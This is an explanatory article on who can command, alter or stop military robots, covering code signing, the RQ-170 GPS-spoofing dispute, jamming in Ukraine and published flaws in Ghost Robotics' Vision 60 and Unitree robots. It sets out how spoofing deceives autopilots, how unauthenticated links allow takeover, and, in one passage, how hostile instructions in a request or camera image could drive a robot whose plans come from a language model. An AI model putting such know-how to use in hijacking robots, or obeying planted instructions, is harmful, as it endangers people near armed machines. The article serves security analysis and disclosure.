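# Hacking, code changes and off switches in military robots: who can control a machine that runs on software

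## Who can command, change or stop a military robot

A military robot is an unmanned vehicle, aircraft or vessel that an armed force uses for work such as reconnaissance, carrying supplies, clearing mines or firing weapons. Some are remote-controlled and do little without a person at the controls. Others find their own way to a point that a soldier has marked on a map, and some designs can select and attack targets without further human input. In all of them, software turns human instructions into movement, so the robot's behaviour depends on which software it runs and which messages that software accepts. Anyone who can forge those messages, replace the software or cut off something the robot needs can redirect or stop it.

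The manufacturer makes the robot or writes its software. A supplier provides something the robot depends on after delivery, such as updates, a satellite link or an AI model, and the manufacturer is often a supplier too. The owner is the state or armed force that has the robot and decides who may use it, while the operator is the person or unit that uses it on a mission. An outside attacker has no rightful access and must find a way in. The other four can also disagree with one another. For example, an owner may want to change behaviour that the manufacturer has locked in, or an operator may want to do something the owner has forbidden.

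### The parts of the robot

A military robot has much the same parts as the civilian drones described in Rout and Kumar's *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025). Sensors such as gyroscopes, cameras and satellite positioning receivers supply data on the machine's position and surroundings. A controller runs the software that turns a goal, such as a point on a map, into settings for the motors. That software runs on top of firmware. *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), a notice from the US standards agency NIST, defines firmware as low-level control software that stays in the hardware when the power goes off. A command link connects the robot to a ground control station by radio, mobile network or satellite, carrying orders to the robot and returning video, position and battery readings.

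Two more parts are easier to overlook: the update and maintenance channel, and outside services. New software arrives through the update channel, perhaps by a cable at a depot or a download. Crews rarely use this channel, but whoever controls it can replace the rest of the robot's software. The outside services are positioning satellites, communications satellites and, in some newer designs, a language model on another company's servers.

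Different parties can control different parts of the same machine. *Towards data-driven autonomous cyber defence for military unmanned vehicles* (Kaasen, Grov and colleagues, 2022) describes work with a THeMIS, a tracked ground robot made by Milrem Robotics and owned by Norway's defence research establishment. The robot has two main computers. One drives the motors and brakes, and only Milrem can access or configure it, so the owner cannot change how the robot brakes. The other runs the owner's own sensor and self-driving software, so the owner can change how the robot chooses its path. This second computer sends driving commands to the Milrem computer.

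### False input, changed code and stoppages

To give a robot false commands, an attacker must reach its command link and get the robot to accept them. Two defences against this are encryption, which scrambles a message so that only a holder of the right key can read it, and authentication, which checks that a command comes from the person or machine it appears to come from. *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* (Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro, 2025) reports that many of the cheap commercial vehicles armies now buy use command protocols with neither. A published flaw in Ghost Robotics' four-legged Vision 60 is of this type.

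Army radios encrypt their traffic, but encryption doesn't help once the enemy has captured a control station that is already on the network. Rebolo and colleagues built a prototype to deal with this problem by separating a station's identity from its authority. A certificate proves which station sent a command, and a separate credential, signed by the commander, sets out what that station may do with a particular vehicle and until when. If a station is captured, the commander broadcasts a list of cancelled certificates, and every vehicle that receives the list drops its connection to the station. The commander can also cancel a single permission and pass control to another station. In trials with laptops and a tablet standing in for the real equipment, that took about 0.3 seconds over Wi-Fi and 1.2 to 1.8 seconds when an army radio carried the commander's orders. A vehicle that doesn't receive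 the list will keep obeying the captured station until the station's credential expires. The design also assumes that nobody has compromised the commander's own terminal, and it offers no protection against a commander who misuses their authority.

An attacker may not need a password to feed a robot false sensor data. Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as true. A false positioning signal, for example, can lead a drone to the wrong place even though every command it follows is genuine. False input mostly works only as long as someone keeps supplying it, though a crash or a shot fired cannot be undone. When Kaasen and colleagues injected false traffic inside the THeMIS, some effects ended when the traffic stopped, but a false emergency stop needed a specific command to clear, and one experiment had side effects that only a restart fixed.

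Changing the code takes deeper access. An attacker needs the update channel, a maintenance port or a flaw that gives root access, which is full control of a computer, including the power to change its software. Altered software can survive a restart, stay inactive until the robot reaches a certain place, and report normal operation in the meantime. Rout and Kumar grade attacks on drones by how hard it is to recover from them, ranging from attacks where the drone recovers quickly to those where the victim has to replace hardware or restore the whole system. Owners and manufacturers also change code legitimately through the same update channel.

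Stopping a robot can take less access than commanding or changing it. Jamming drowns out its radio signal and requires a strong enough transmitter within range, but no secret information. The link usually returns when the jamming ends. Until then, the robot halts, goes home or carries on alone, depending on how it was programmed. A kill switch, which disables the machine on command, requires either authority over the link or code installed beforehand, and its effect can be temporary or permanent. A supplier can stop a robot without hacking it, by withdrawing a service it depends on. Cutting a satellite link takes effect at once, while withholding updates takes effect over months or years. This is one reason foreign buyers of the F-35 fighter worry about the United States keeping control of the jet's software.

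### A robot that accepts only signed updates

Code signing is the usual defence against changed code. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) describes the separate roles of developer, signer and verifier. The developer writes the program. The signer uses a private key, in effect a very long secret number, to compute a signature from the program's exact contents. The verifier, here the robot, stores the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. If anybody alters the program after signing, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows who controlled the code when they signed it and that it has not changed since, but not that the code is safe. The paper lists the signing of malicious code among the threats to such a system.

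Start-up checks apply the same idea each time a machine switches on. The US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) describes how they work on ordinary computers. The firmware checks each start-up program against a list of banned software and then a list of trusted software, and refuses any program that is banned or missing from the trusted list. A master key controls who may change the lists. Vendors normally install that key, and most owners accept the vendors' judgement about what to trust, but owners can customise the system and decide for themselves.

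Suppose, then, that an army buys 200 tracked robots that install and start only signed software. A separate company supplies their satellite link.

| Party | Manufacturer alone holds the key | Owner alone holds the key | A thief has a copy of the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Can change any behaviour, add limits or decline to fix a flaw | Can offer updates, which the robots refuse until the owner signs them | Cannot prove by signature alone that an update is its own |
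| Owner | Chooses missions and operators but cannot rewrite the software | Can rewrite anything, given the source code and the engineers | Has to replace the trusted key in 200 robots |
| Operator | Uses the functions that the software offers | The same, unless the owner approves more | May be driving altered software without knowing it |
| Satellite supplier | Can cut the link but not change the code | The same | The same |
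| Outside attacker | Can jam, spoof and exploit flaws in the genuine software | The same, with the owner's signing office as a new target | Can install its own software on any robot it can reach |

If the manufacturer holds the key needed to approve software updates, it controls the robot's program even though the army owns the machine. For example, if the company programs the robot not to fire inside a marked zone, neither the army nor the operator can remove that rule with an update. An operator may still be able to get around the rule by redrawing the zone or feeding it a false position, because the key protects the code but not the information people give the robot.

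Moving the key to the owner only partly reverses the dependence. The key lets the army approve software, but writing software also takes source code, documentation, test equipment and people who know the machine. An army without these will end up signing whatever the manufacturer sends, which could include a backdoor, a hidden way in left by someone who built or altered the system. The army's staff also become a danger, since whoever runs the signing office can change all 200 robots at once. As a safeguard, Cooper and colleagues mention requiring two or more trusted people to approve each signature. The army and the company could also set up the robots to require both their signatures, so that neither could change the software without the other's approval.

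The theft of a key is hard to notice because the thief can copy it and leave the original in place. The thief must still deliver a false update through the update channel, a depot or direct contact with the robots, but the robots will then treat it as genuine. Something similar has happened with ordinary computers. The NSA reports that vendors shipped some machines with test keys still installed, and that the public disclosure of such keys let attackers bypass the start-up check. Withdrawing trust from vulnerable software can also be difficult. The BlackLotus malware exploited a flaw in the program that starts Windows, and the list of vulnerable versions to ban was too long for the memory of many devices. Infected machines also continued to report that their checks were active. A robot out of radio contact would be harder to fix than an office computer because nobody could send it a new list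 or key.

Signing also does not fix flaws in the genuine software. An attacker who exploits one may gain root access while the robot is running. A start-up check would catch the tampering only at the next restart, and only if it covers the files the attacker changed.

### What physical possession changes

Someone with physical access to a robot doesn't need the radio link and can open the case, use the maintenance ports and copy the storage. Rebolo and colleagues assume that an enemy who captures a vehicle or a control station will extract its keys, credentials and logs, and could pose as that unit until the commander cancels the keys and credentials. An attacker can also tamper with a robot without changing its software. Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, include an adversary who fits a device between a robot's camera and its computer to alter the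 picture.

A captured robot should not contain the private signing key, because it needs only the public key to check signatures. Capturing one of the army's 200 robots therefore exposes that robot's contents and perhaps a way into its radio network, but does not let the captor update the other 199. The captor can also replace the robot's computer, which avoids the signature check but requires writing software to drive the machine. An owner who cannot get into the manufacturer's code can do the same.

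### What autonomy adds

Most of the security weaknesses in military robots also exist in other modern weapons. Vignard's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 report published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), separates the weaknesses that autonomous weapons share with conventional ones from those that autonomy creates or worsens. The shared weaknesses include vulnerability to jamming, commercial parts not designed to military security standards, and backdoors or mistakes in purchased code. A single flaw may also be present in every weapon of a class.

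There is good evidence that weapon systems can be hacked. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2018 that Pentagon testers had taken control of weapon systems under development with relatively simple tools and largely gone unnoticed, partly because of poor password management and unencrypted communications. Programme officials believed their systems were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic. The tests ran from 2012 to 2017 and found mission-critical flaws in nearly all the systems under development, according to the passage quoted in CyberScoop's *GAO report shows how easy it is to hack DOD weapon systems*.

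Vignard's account of what autonomy adds relies more on reasoning and analogies from civilian computing than on tests of weapons. The central worry is that when a robot works out of contact, its operators cannot tell whether someone has compromised it and may have no way to repair it, recall it or shut it down. Long missions make this worse by giving an adversary more time. Vignard cites an estimate that software flaws of this kind went unrepaired for ten months on average, and Heartbleed, a flaw present in much of the world's computing, went undiscovered for nearly two and a half years.

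Learning systems add another difficulty because their useful behaviour can look like a fault. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against Lee Sedol that experts called non-human. Operators who get used to such surprises lose one way of noticing tampering. Altered inputs can also deceive learned models. A small change to a stop sign can make a neural network read it as a speed limit, and an enemy could try to make a weapon misclassify targets in the same way.

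Newer designs give attackers more ways to insert instructions. Nagaraja and colleagues examined a ground robot whose plans come from a language model in the cloud, and traced how a hostile instruction could enter through a user's typed request, a camera image or an outside service and make the robot move. On the path from the user's request, they found no independent check of what an instruction meant before it reached the motors. They analyzed a design and did not attack a working robot, although each path they traced is based on at least one published attack. Authentication would not close these paths, because it can confirm that an image came from the right camera even when the image shows a sign with a hostile instruction on it.

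A robot that needs no communications link cannot be crippled by losing one, and Vignard notes that some people therefore see jamming as an argument for more autonomy. But while the robot is out of contact, it cannot receive an order to stop, a corrected program or notice that a credential has been cancelled.

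## Iran's capture of an American RQ-170 drone and the use of false navigation signals

In early December 2011, operators working for the CIA lost control of an RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed American stealth surveillance drone. It came down near Kashmar, about 140 miles inside north-eastern Iran, and Iranian state television soon showed it almost intact. Iran says its specialists steered it there with false navigation signals, while the United States says it malfunctioned.

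### What Iran and the United States said

President Obama in effect confirmed on 12 December that the drone was American by saying he had asked Iran to return it (Ferran, *Obama*, 2011). US officials said the drone was on a classified mission over western Afghanistan when a fault made its operators lose control, and that it then glided across the border and crashed. A Pentagon spokesman said there was no sign of "hostile activity of any kind". Iran's military first said it had shot the drone down and later said it had used an electronic attack.

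The detailed Iranian version comes from one unnamed engineer, who said he was working on the captured drone's systems. He told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, that Iranian specialists first jammed the drone's communications, which made it switch to autopilot. They then fed it false GPS positions, so that it landed in Iran while its instruments showed it at its home base in Afghanistan. By his account, nobody had to break into the control link. He said banners hid the drone's underside on television because it was damaged in the landing, as the site's altitude differed from the real base's by a few metres.

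The damaged belly is weak evidence for either account, because a drone gliding down with nobody in control would probably land badly too. The rest of the drone was in good condition, which is harder to reconcile with the American account, and the Monitor noted that officials who blamed a malfunction could not explain it.

The main objection to the Iranian account is that a CIA drone should have been using encrypted military GPS signals, which are extremely hard to forge. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) called the claim "highly questionable" for this reason. It also reported a conjecture that could make the claim plausible. If the drone's software switched to civilian GPS whenever it lost the military signals, Iran could have jammed the military signals and forged the civilian ones. Some American engineers objected that the RQ-170 steers mainly by inertial navigation, which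 tracks the aircraft's own movements and needs no outside signal. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith also doubted the story in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?* (2011). However, a former US Navy electronic warfare specialist told the Monitor that even combat-grade GPS was very susceptible to manipulation.

The United States has the data its operators received before they lost control, and Iran has whatever the drone stored about its position and the signals it was using. These records could settle how Iran captured the drone, but neither country has published them. Neither is a neutral witness, since Iran gains prestige from a hijacking and the United States would have good reason not to confirm a technique that worked against one of its most secret aircraft.

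### How a false position moves a machine

A GPS receiver works out its position and speed from radio signals sent by several satellites. These signals are weak on arrival, so a much closer transmitter can overpower them. Civilian GPS is also unencrypted and has no authentication, as the Texas researchers explained in Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace*.

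Suppose a drone is hovering at 20 metres, as ordered. Its autopilot repeatedly compares the measured height with the ordered height and corrects any difference. An attacker then sends false navigation signals that raise the measured height to 30 metres. The autopilot lowers the drone by 10 metres, so it hovers at a true height of 10 metres while reporting 20. Raising the measured height by another 10 metres would bring the drone to the ground.

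False signals can also cause horizontal errors. If they shift the measured position 5 kilometres to the east, a drone heading for its home base will arrive 5 kilometres west of it. The Iranian engineer described a much larger shift of this kind, in which the drone carried out its ordinary landing routine in the wrong country.

None of these examples involves changing the code, so a code-signing check would find nothing wrong. Some soldiers load altered firmware onto commercial DJI drones, but an attacker who sends false signals doesn't need to. Better software could still help by comparing GPS with other sensors and rejecting a position that doesn't match their readings.

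### The Texas tests

The Iranian story prompted a group at the University of Texas at Austin to find out how hard it would be to steer a drone that relied on civilian GPS. The US Department of Homeland Security let them try at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 19 June 2012, provided they brought their own aircraft. They used a Hornet Mini, a helicopter drone of a type that police forces flew. It was about five feet long, weighed about 10 pounds and cost $80,000, according to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012).

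The drone automatically held its position 50 to 60 feet above the desert while the team transmitted counterfeit signals from a hilltop 620 metres away. The signals matched the real ones closely enough to take over the receiver without an obvious jump. When the team made the measured position drift, the drone moved the other way to compensate. In the last three runs, they forced it downwards, and a safety pilot had to take control to prevent a crash.

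The Hornet Mini took its height from an altimeter and ignored the height given by GPS, but its software still used the vertical speed from GPS to update its estimate of height. False GPS readings showing a climb were therefore enough to make the drone sink, despite the altimeter.

Shepard and colleagues claimed short-term control in three dimensions, not the ability to fly the drone wherever they liked. False signals break the process an autopilot uses to hold its position, so the attacker has to hold it instead. To do this, the attacker must know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment, predict how its autopilot will react and estimate its intended destination. Making a drone crash is much easier. Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014), in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, later worked out the conditions for capturing a drone's navigation and, separately,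 how much control the attacker has afterwards.

The test conditions also favoured the attackers. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) includes a statement from the drone's manufacturer that the target was unprotected and the conditions were ideal, with the mode for flying without GPS switched off. The Texas team wrote that they had tested the aircraft as sold. Both could be true if that mode was optional.

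These limits apply to the Iranian engineer's claim that Iran landed the RQ-170 at a chosen place with little damage, which would require the difficult kind of control. A drone already returning home on autopilot would fly the approach itself, but Iran would still have had to keep the false position consistent all the way to the ground and deceive a receiver that should have been using military signals. The Texas tests make the Iranian story more plausible only if the drone had fallen back on civilian GPS, and nobody outside the two governments knows whether it could.

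The Texas equipment was also hard to build. The team estimated that somewhat more than 100 university researchers worldwide could build it from scratch with a year's work, and that a jammer was far easier to make. In his testimony to Congress, *Taking It to the House* (2012), Humphreys, the group's leader, said there was no quick, cheap fix. He recommended spoof-resistant navigation for civilian drones heavier than 18 pounds, which would have exempted the Hornet Mini.

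Later retellings have dropped many of the caveats. Defense One's *How Terrorists Are Turning Robots Into Weapons*, adapted from a book, gives the impression that the students hijacked one of the Department of Homeland Security's drones, and it presents Iran's spoofing of the RQ-170 as fact.

### Jamming and spoofing in Ukraine

In Russia's war on Ukraine, both sides jam and spoof signals every day. Ukraine's best-known system against long-range weapons is Lima, a network of ground transmitters that blocks satellite navigation and substitutes false coordinates. Phones in Kyiv often show their users in Lima, Peru, while it is running, according to ABC Color's *Ucrania recurre a la guerra radioelectrónica para repeler los ataques aéreos rusos* (2026). A Russian missile that loses the satellite signal can continue by inertial navigation, but its error grows by about 2 kilometres for every 100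 kilometres flown, according to UNIAN's *Ракеты падают в поля*, which relays a Politico article. Lima's developers say they can add several more kilometres to that error.

Drones and missiles brought down by electronic warfare are hard to count. Ukraine's military calls a weapon "locationally lost" when it disappears without being shot down, as a Lima commander explains in Digi24's *Cum au reușit ucrainenii să neutraluzeze racheta „de neoprit” a lui Putin* (2026). Some of these weapons turn up elsewhere. A Belarusian monitoring group counted 38 Russian attack drones entering Belarus over two days in November 2024, according to Euromaidan Press' *ISW* (2024). Others may have broken down. Ukraine won't say how often electronic warfare rather than in-flight failure brings down a drone or missile, and it can be hard to tell the difference, as Mint's *The silent electronic battleground shaping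 the future of warfare* points out. It is similarly hard to tell whether electronic warfare or a malfunction brought down the RQ-170. Official totals may not help, because the General Staff's weekly figure in UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* combines drones that Ukraine shot down with those it jammed.

| Period | Drones covered | Result | Who counted | Reported by |
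|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 December 2024 | 110 launched at Ukraine | 50 lost to electronic interference, 52 shot down | Ukrainian figures cited by the Institute for the Study of War | Euromaidan Press |
| 18 months to about May 2026 | Shahed long-range attack drones | 20,500 suppressed by Lima | Cascade, which makes Lima | UNIAN |
| A year to autumn 2026 | More than 11,500 detected by one company's systems | About 7,500 neutralised | Phantom Defense, which makes the systems | Mint |
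| Early autumn 2026 | Drones attacking Kyiv | About 40% diverted | Unnamed military experts | ABC Color |
| 22–28 November 2026 | More than 1,900 launched at Ukraine | Nearly 1,600 shot down or jammed | Ukraine's General Staff | UA.News |

All of these numbers come from one side of the war, and two come from companies with equipment to sell. Phantom Defense has the strongest method, since it confirms its results by intercepting the drones' own video, but its total leaves out drones that its systems never detected. The figures can't be added together or read as a trend, because they cover different drones and different kinds of success. They are strong evidence that electronic interference diverts or stops large numbers of drones, but they don't show that Ukraine can steer those drones where it wants. Diverted drones often still carry their warheads when they come down.

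Some Ukrainian units have gained limited control of Russian drones. An officer with the call sign "Secret" describes two methods in The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (2026). Some Russian drones turn back when they lose their signal, so his unit switches its jammer on and off to keep them circling until they run out of fuel. His unit has also posed as the Russian operator and sent false commands, which for a time made drones lose their controller and fall. Both methods depend on how Russian engineers have programmed the drone, and he says a change to its programming or hardware can make a method useless overnight.

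The fighting over Kyiv in autumn 2026 shows how quickly this can happen. Once satellite jamming was diverting many of its drones, Russia began steering them by radio. SpaceX had blocked Russia's unauthorised Starlink terminals in February, so Russian forces used mesh radios, which pass a signal from one aircraft to the next and let a distant pilot see through the drone's camera. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, describes a September strike on a Kyiv business centre in which a second drone circled nearly 3 kilometres above the target and relayed the signal. Ukraine responded by jamming the radio links as well. Jammed drones flew around the city looking for a signal, which gave air defences more time to shoot them down.

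Russia then changed what the drones do when they lose contact. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, says they now use their own sensors to navigate from their last good satellite position towards somewhere such as the city centre. In UNN's *Kyiv is being shelled "at random" using an autonomous guidance system* (2026), he says that both layers of jamming were working on 2 December and that Russia was therefore striking the city almost at random. Attacks on the capital that week killed at least 32 people, ABC Color reported. Jamming had made it harder for Russia to hit a particular building, but Russian programmers still decided what a drone would do without a signal, and they chose to let it hit whatever was in its path.

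### What the countermeasures leave exposed

Russia's mesh radios extend a drone's range but still send signals that Ukraine can jam. Optical fibre avoids this by carrying commands and video through a cable between the drone and its operator. Mint reports that fibre makes drones slower and less manoeuvrable. They can go only as far as the cable reaches, and the operator loses control if it breaks. Fibre also doesn't protect the operator's position or a captured control station.

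Some drones navigate by camera instead of by satellite signal. Russia's Susanin system compares the ground below with images stored on the drone, and Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that these include Google's. Jamming does not stop a camera from working, but fog, darkness or a changed landscape can make the ground hard to recognise. Beskrestnov says in UNN's *New technologies in Russian drones* that Russia's optical and inertial systems still need work. Anyone able to alter the stored images or route before launch could also send the drone to the wrong place without transmitting anything.

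On some Russian drones, a pilot selects a target on the video feed and onboard software then steers towards it, even if jamming cuts the link. This protects the final part of the flight, when jamming would otherwise be most useful to the defender. But a pilot who has chosen the wrong target, or who sees a civilian walk into view, may be unable to call off the attack. The software can also lock on to the wrong object, and AI navigation remains unreliable over long distances, according to a manager at the German drone manufacturer Quantum Systems.

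### Claims that ground robots can be turned on their owners

False navigation signals are less useful against a ground robot that a soldier steers by watching its camera feed. To turn such a robot on its owner, an attacker would have to forge its driving and firing commands, keep the real operator from taking back control, and know what the robot was facing.

Rambler's *Хакер раскрыл способы вывода из строя новейших боевых роботов ВСУ* quotes a Russian hacker known as PalachPro, who discussed hacking combat robots in April 2026. The article opens by claiming that Ukraine's newest combat robots are fairly easy to disable and that an attacker can sometimes turn them against Ukrainian troops. PalachPro is more cautious in the quoted remarks, saying that a takeover is possible "in theory" if a robot uses radio with weak encryption, and that control by optical fibre makes it much harder. He considers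 physical destruction or powerful jamming more effective than trying to hack a robot's controller under fire.

This is a partisan claim. PalachPro was speaking to a Russian outlet about enemy equipment, and he named no model, flaw or incident. A Russian source in wartime would be expected to say the robots are easy to disable. His doubt about remote takeover is more believable, since a Russian hacker had every reason to boast about it. His condition about weak encryption is also realistic, since many of the cheap vehicles that Rebolo and colleagues describe have no encryption.

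The Ukrainian accounts of false commands are better evidence that a hijacking might work, because they come from a unit that says it has used such commands. But those commands made flying drones fall, and neither these accounts nor PalachPro's describe a ground robot firing on its own side. An attacker who has found a slow, thinly armoured robot can usually stop it more easily with an explosive drone.

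## Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 and armed Unitree robots: published flaws in walking machines

Ghost Robotics, an American company, makes the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use for jobs such as guarding bases and are now testing as a weapon carrier. Since October 2025, researchers working with Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, have published six flaws in it. The most serious would let an attacker drive the robot by posing as its operator's tablet. The Russian hacker PalachPro considered this kind of takeover possible "in theory" against Ukrainian ground robots, but the researchers named the model, the software version and the missing protection. Nobody is known to have used any of these flaws in a real attack.

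### Who uses the Vision 60

The US Marine Corps, Army and Air Force all use the Vision 60, according to a press release from Ghost Robotics (2025). On its website, the company says one of the robots has guarded the perimeter of an Air Force base. But the Vision 60 is not yet standard equipment. The defence publisher Janes reported in December 2025 that the US military still had no formal requirement for four-legged ground robots, although the services had advised the company on a mechanical arm for breaching and bomb disposal.

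Skyborne Technologies fits weapons to the Vision 60 and sells the armed robot as CODiAQ. In May 2026 the company announced that the Pentagon had cleared CODiAQ for operational tests and combat evaluations, as Taylor (2026) reported in *Armed robotic quadruped to undergo special operations evaluations*. A $6.5 million contract covers 14 robots and 28 weapon payloads for US Special Operations Command to evaluate, with a human operator in control.

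Taiwan's state arms institute showed its own versions of Ghost Robotics' robot dog, built under licence, in June 2026. One carries a remote-controlled gun turret and uses AI to recognise several targets at once, according to 方 in *中科院秀Ghost機器狗整合進度 AI巡檢偵察、火力追蹤鎖定全包辦*. The robot weighs about 52 kilograms and can walk at 2.5 metres per second with a 10-kilogram load. The institute wants Taiwanese companies to supply the motors, cameras and computers, and plans mass production once development ends.

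### Six flaws and the access they require

INCIBE published three of the flaws on 17 October 2025 in *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), which covers version 0.27.2 of the robot's software. It published three more on 27 July 2026 in *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), which covers version 5.5.0 of the control app. Each flaw has a CVE number, its entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws, and a CVSS score, which rates its severity from 0 to 10.

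| Flaw | Score | Missing protection | Access the attacker needs | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-41108 | 9.2 | No encryption or authentication on the command link | A connection to that link, by Wi-Fi or mobile network | The attacker poses as the control tablet and takes full control |
| CVE-2025-41109 | 8.7 | No authentication on the physical ports | Physical contact with the robot | The attacker enters the robot's internal network and can monitor all its data |
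| CVE-2025-41110 | 7.0 | Wi-Fi and login credentials stored in the control app | The credentials from the app and a connection to the robot's Wi-Fi | The attacker can read all the robot's data and take full control |
| CVE-2026-12989 | 8.7 | No login for the administration page | A connection to the robot's internal Wi-Fi | The attacker can watch the cameras, move the robot, manage its sensors and trigger the emergency stop |
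| CVE-2026-12990 | 7.7 | No proper check on who joins a control session | A nearby network connection and an altered app, while the operator is at work | The attacker watches the video and partly interacts with the robot, unnoticed |
| CVE-2026-12991 | 8.7 | No cryptographic check that messages are genuine and unaltered | A place on the local network | The attacker disconnects the operator and prevents them from regaining control |

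The command-link flaw, CVE-2025-41108, has the highest score because an attacker may not need to be near the robot. The Vision 60 accepts any valid command from any device, and its command language closely follows a widely documented one. The flaw's score also reflects that the attack works only under certain conditions, but the advisory doesn't describe them.

INCIBE seems to have swapped the ratings of two flaws. It classed the open ports as a built-in credentials flaw exploitable from a nearby network, and rated the credentials stored in the app as requiring physical access. Other assessments reverse this. The US vulnerability database treats the ports flaw as requiring physical access, according to the copy in AKAOMA's *CVE-2025-41109 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2025). Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-43061 · Ghost Robotics · Vision 60* (2025) rates the stored-credentials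 flaw as exploitable from a nearby network and scores it 8.8, using an older version of the scoring system. The stored credentials are therefore probably the more serious flaw, despite their lower score in the advisory.

The flaws published in July 2026 affect what an attacker can do after getting in. With the session flaw, CVE-2026-12990, the real operator stays connected and may not know that somebody else is watching the same video. If the robot is scouting, the enemy learns where it is looking, an advantage that seizing the robot would end. The lockout flaw, CVE-2026-12991, would suit an attacker who wants to take the robot from its operator. Together, the six published flaws would let an attacker drive the robot, see through its cameras and keep the operator from taking it back. None of them concerns the firing of a weapon.

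### Missing fixes and untested conditions

Both advisories reported no fix and no known exploitation. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation of the command-link flaw in its October 2025 assessment, according to INCIBE's *Improper Authentication vulnerability in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025). On 4 December 2026, Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) still listed the July flaws as having no reported fix. Ghost Robotics does not appear to have answered either advisory publicly. It may have sent corrected software to military customers without announcing it, since manufacturers have no duty to tell INCIBE what they supply to an army.

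The two advisories cover software with different version numbers, and INCIBE does not say whether version 5.5.0 repaired any of the earlier flaws. But in July 2026, nine months after INCIBE published the same basic weakness, the robot's communications still lacked a cryptographic check on who was sending commands. This suggests that Ghost Robotics had not added one to the version the researchers examined.

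The advisories don't include results from a network that an army had hardened. An army could send the Vision 60's commands over its own encrypted radios and switch off the robot's ordinary Wi-Fi, so outsiders couldn't reach the unprotected link. That should block most of the published attacks, but it wouldn't stop someone who plugged into a port or had already got onto the army's network, because the robot would still accept their commands. The advisories also don't cover CODiAQ or the Taiwanese gun robot, whose weapon controls may run over a separate, better protected link. Even then, an attacker who controlled only the legs could turn an armed robot away from its target or walk it over to the enemy.

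An owner can add encrypted radios without changing the robot's software, but making the robot check who is commanding it requires a software change, which generally means waiting for the manufacturer. Ghost Robotics' control of the code may therefore prevent an army from repairing the flaw itself, while doing little to stop an attacker who can send valid commands. Taiwan could find the repair easier if its licence includes the source code and the right to alter it.

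### The remote cut-off on Unitree's robot dogs

Unitree Robotics, a Chinese company, sells walking robots cheap enough for hobbyists, universities and police forces to buy. Martina (2026) reports in *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* that Unitree's most successful robot dogs drew on research the US military had helped fund. In July 2022 a video of a robot dog with a submachine gun strapped to its back spread widely online. The hacker Kevin Finisterre, who posts as d0tslash, identified it as a Unitree machine and announced that he could make one collapse.

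Finisterre found a remote cut-off in the documentation, according to a Motherboard report quoted in Slashdot's *Hacker Finds Kill Switch For Submachine Gun-Wielding Robot Dog*. A receiver on the board that distributes battery power shuts the robot down when it detects a particular radio signal. Unitree shipped some dogs with a remote control that sends the signal. Finisterre copied the signal with a small handheld device, and the dog in his video seized up and fell over.

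The official record, INCIBE's *CVE-2022-2675* (2022), confirms that anyone within normal radio range can power down a Unitree Go 1 without authentication. It gives the flaw a score of 6.5 and lists the earlier A1 as possibly affected. OpenCVE's *CVE-2022-2675* (2022) lists no fix or workaround from Unitree.

Finisterre demonstrated the cut-off on an unarmed dog connected to an external power supply, so he did not show that anyone could stop the armed robot in the video under field conditions. Because the cut-off only removes power, it also gave him no control over where a dog walked or what a gun on its back did.

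If a robot is about to walk into someone, the nearest person should be able to use its emergency stop without looking for a password. On a battlefield, though, the nearest person may be an enemy soldier. Unitree could have made each robot respond only to its own remote, but then losing the remote would have left bystanders with no quick way to stop the robot. The Vision 60 has a similar problem, since the July 2026 advisory lists the emergency stop among the functions open to anyone on the robot's Wi-Fi.

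The Go1 also had a more powerful hidden feature. Tenable's *CVE-2025-2894* (2025) describes an undocumented backdoor that gives the manufacturer, and anyone else with the right access key, complete remote control through an internet service. AHA!, the group that published the flaw, warns in its own *CVE-2025-2894* that an attacker could also use the robot to get into its owner's network, and notes that police and armed forces sometimes use robots of this kind.

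Neither record includes a case of Unitree taking over a customer's robot. Andreas Makris, who found the backdoor with Finisterre, said he could not tell whether Unitree added such weaknesses on purpose or was careless. The immediate danger to an army that has bought the robot is much the same either way, because someone outside its chain of command can drive the machine.

### Root access to Unitree's newer robots

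Makris and Finisterre disclosed another flaw on 20 September 2025, this time in four newer models, the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. Unitree had built the same encryption keys into its robots to protect the Bluetooth connection used for setting up Wi-Fi, and Makris had already published those keys. Anyone within Bluetooth range could get root access, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). An infected robot could then find and infect other Unitree robots nearby.

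The researchers' published demonstration only restarted a robot. Makris warned that an attacker could instead hide a program that ran at every start-up, sent out data and blocked new firmware without the owner's knowledge. He was particularly worried about Nottinghamshire Police in England, who had begun testing a Go2.

Unitree handled the disclosure badly at first. The researchers contacted the company in May 2025, and it stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after the researchers made the flaws public, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would soon send them to users.

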